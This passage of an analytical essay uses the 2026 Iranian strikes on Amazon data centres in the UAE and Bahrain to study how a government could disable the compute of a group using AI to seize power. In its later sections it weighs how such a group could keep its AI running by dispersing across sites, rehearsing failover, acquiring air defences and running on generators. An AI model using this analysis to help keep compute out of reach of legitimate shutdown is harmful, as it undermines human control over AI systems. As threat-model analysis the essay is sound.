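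On Saturday 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states with drones and missiles, according to the technology news site The Stack. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The time comes from Amazon's notice, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies the objects as Iranian Shahed drones. It puts the strike before sunrise, perhaps because Amazon's notice used Pacific time.

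Services began to fail about 20 minutes after the impact. Amazon said the trouble began at 4:51 p.m. local time, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from Alkira, a networking company that relies on Amazon.

The drones caused only part of the damage. Firefighters shut off the mains supply and the generators while they fought the fire, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The generators therefore couldn't keep the site running, as they would have in an ordinary power cut. Amazon later said that firefighting had also caused water damage at some of its sites. It hasn't said whether the impact or the firefighters stopped the first computers to go down.

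At first Amazon said its other sites in the country were working normally, but its main storage and database services were already producing many errors, according to TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes*. Drones also struck a second site in the UAE, and another damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. Several large banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

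Amazon took nearly 36 hours from its first report of trouble to confirm that drones were responsible. Outsiders could still tell that something was badly wrong because customers' apps had stopped working. A strike on a group's private compute might cause no outages visible to outsiders, and the attacker would then have to judge from satellite images or the group's behaviour whether to strike again.

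### Why the backups failed

Amazon divides its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with its own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a local accident should not affect more than one, but within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can travel between them almost instantly (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If a fire or flood disables one zone, the others take over its work.

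The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. A region designed to survive the loss of one zone can take on only as much work as two zones can handle. If it is running at that limit and two zones fail, the last can carry only half the load. Databases may do worse, since many that keep a copy in each zone need two of the three copies to agree before they accept a change.

Having three zones protects against accidents because they rarely happen in two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit two on the same day.

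Customers could protect themselves against these attacks by keeping backups in another region, but Amazon leaves such backups to them (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Some banks, hospitals and government agencies couldn't legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait for repairs. Data-protection law would presumably not stop a group willing to overthrow a government from moving its data abroad.

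### Six months of repairs

Amazon's repair estimates kept getting longer. On the first day it expected to need several hours once it had permission to restore power. A day or so later it warned that recovery would be prolonged. On 30 April it said restoring normal operations would take several months, and it suspended billing in both regions, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

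By then Iran had attacked again. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region a few weeks after the first strikes, and another attack followed in early April. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that the April attack came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies by name. The loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline. Some customers' work in the UAE continued normally.

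A truce gave Amazon some time, but starting repairs was risky while the fighting could resume, and a chip shortage might delay replacements (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). On 21 July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

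Bahrain said it had intercepted that attack, and Amazon's public dashboard showed no change, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). But the region had been offline since April, so further damage would have changed very little on the dashboard. Satellite images later showed damage at two sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026) lists another hit three days later, on what Iran called "the remnants" of a data centre.

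The United States also attacked a data centre in Iran. By early August the two countries had struck at least five between them, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026).

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, where the damage went beyond what its services were designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no date for finishing. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

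### What the attacks measure

| Interval | What is documented | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to impact | Nothing reliable | When Iran chose its targets and gave the orders |
| Impact to loss of service | About 20 minutes at the first UAE site | The same interval at the other two sites |
| Loss of service to recovery | More than six months, with repairs unfinished on 15 September | How long repairs would have taken after a single attack in peacetime |

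The dates don't show how long Iran needed to respond. It struck the day after Khamenei's death, but it might have chosen the data centres months earlier, or that morning. In April the gap between the Guards' threat and the attack was one day, but they may have planned the attack before issuing the threat. Iran was also at war, so it didn't have to notice a hidden plot or work out who was behind it.

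The 20-minute figure is much more useful because it measures how long a strike takes to have an effect. Even if strikes on other sites took several hours to have an effect, that would add very little to a response time of days.

The six months is harder to interpret, because repeated attacks, the risk of more and a shortage of chips all slowed the work, and Amazon may also have had little reason to hurry. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and had just announced a third data-centre campus in Louisiana. With that much money, the company could replace the lost computing somewhere safer long before it repaired the original buildings.

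A group could therefore regain compute before its damaged data centres were repaired. Most of Amazon's affected customers had re-established their operations in other regions by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Nobody has published how long the moves took, which is the figure that would matter most in a coup. In the earlier example, a three-day outage gave engineers a 53% chance of regaining control of hacked weapons. If the group could restart its AI at another site within an hour, that chance would be about 1%.

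### No known effect on military AI

The American armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that the military used Claude for intelligence assessments, choosing targets and simulating battles during the strikes on Iran. Iran said it had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military. Amazon declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the attacks affected any military computing.

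The strikes may not have affected the most sensitive work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the government keeps classified workloads in US-only facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data, Tom's Hardware reports. The American bombing continued, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody has disclosed where the software used for it was running.

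The attacks are good evidence that drones can stop a banking app, but they provide no evidence about whether drones can stop an army that depends on AI. An army's systems might switch to another site without anyone outside noticing, or they might fail badly and the government might keep quiet.

### Compute at many sites

The attacks disrupted Amazon's cloud only locally. Chan contrasts this with earlier software faults at Amazon that caused outages around the world. A government facing a group with compute at many sites might therefore do better to disable the software that coordinates them than to bomb each one, provided it has the access to do so.

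A group that needs only a few hundred chips could switch almost at once to a spare copy of its AI in another region, but a group that needs 100,000 would have to find that many idle. Justin Copie, whose company is one of Amazon's partners, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. If the group ran the cloud company, it could displace other customers, but they would notice.

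Spreading out also makes preparation harder. Each additional site needs chips, power and staff, or at least a contract with somebody who has them, so it gives outsiders another chance to notice something odd. The group also has to test the switch from one site to another beforehand, or its first real test will come during the coup.

### Air defence

Amazon's fences, guards and cameras were meant to stop intruders on the ground, not drones. The host countries had air defences, but these also had to protect many other sites. ACLED (2026), which tracks armed conflict, found that Iran and the groups it backs hit energy facilities most often, followed by airports and ports, with data centres among many other commercial targets. The attacks on data centres were therefore one part of a wider campaign, and the sites had no dedicated air defence. A campaign aimed mainly at compute might have achieved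 more, and a defended site might have survived longer.

Air defence and dispersal are more effective together. Suppose each missile has an independent 50% chance of getting through, and one that does disables a site. Five missiles would disable a single site about 97% of the time. If the group has 20 such sites, firing five missiles at each, or 100 in total, would disable all of them only about 53% of the time. But if the group can't operate with fewer than half of its sites, the same attack would almost certainly stop it. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of air defence, because an attacker with enough time could see which sites had survived and fire at them again.

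A company that tried to acquire missile defences would probably be asked why, but the attacks in the Gulf have made such a request less suspicious. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, told the Guardian that companies building data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground. A president seizing power could order the army to protect the sites and cite Iran as the reason.

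### Cutting the power instead

A home government may be able to cut the power to a data centre, which Iran could not do in the UAE. The firefighters' response there was close to an example of this with a cooperative operator, since they cut the power and Amazon waited for permission before turning it back on.

A hostile operator would not let firefighters in, and if mains power were cut, it could keep the site running on generators, as Incirlik did for about a week. Bombing can also damage the generators and cooling equipment, which often stand in the open. A government that wants to avoid bombing would have to stop fuel deliveries and wait, or send in troops.

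A power cut also lasts only as long as the people who ordered it control the grid. If the group captures the grid operator on the second day, it can restart its data centre within hours, provided the equipment survived the shutdown. It couldn't do that if the machines had been burnt and flooded. A government confident of keeping the grid should probably cut the power and leave the computers intact, but one that expects to lose the grid within a day has a stronger reason to do damage that takes months to repair.
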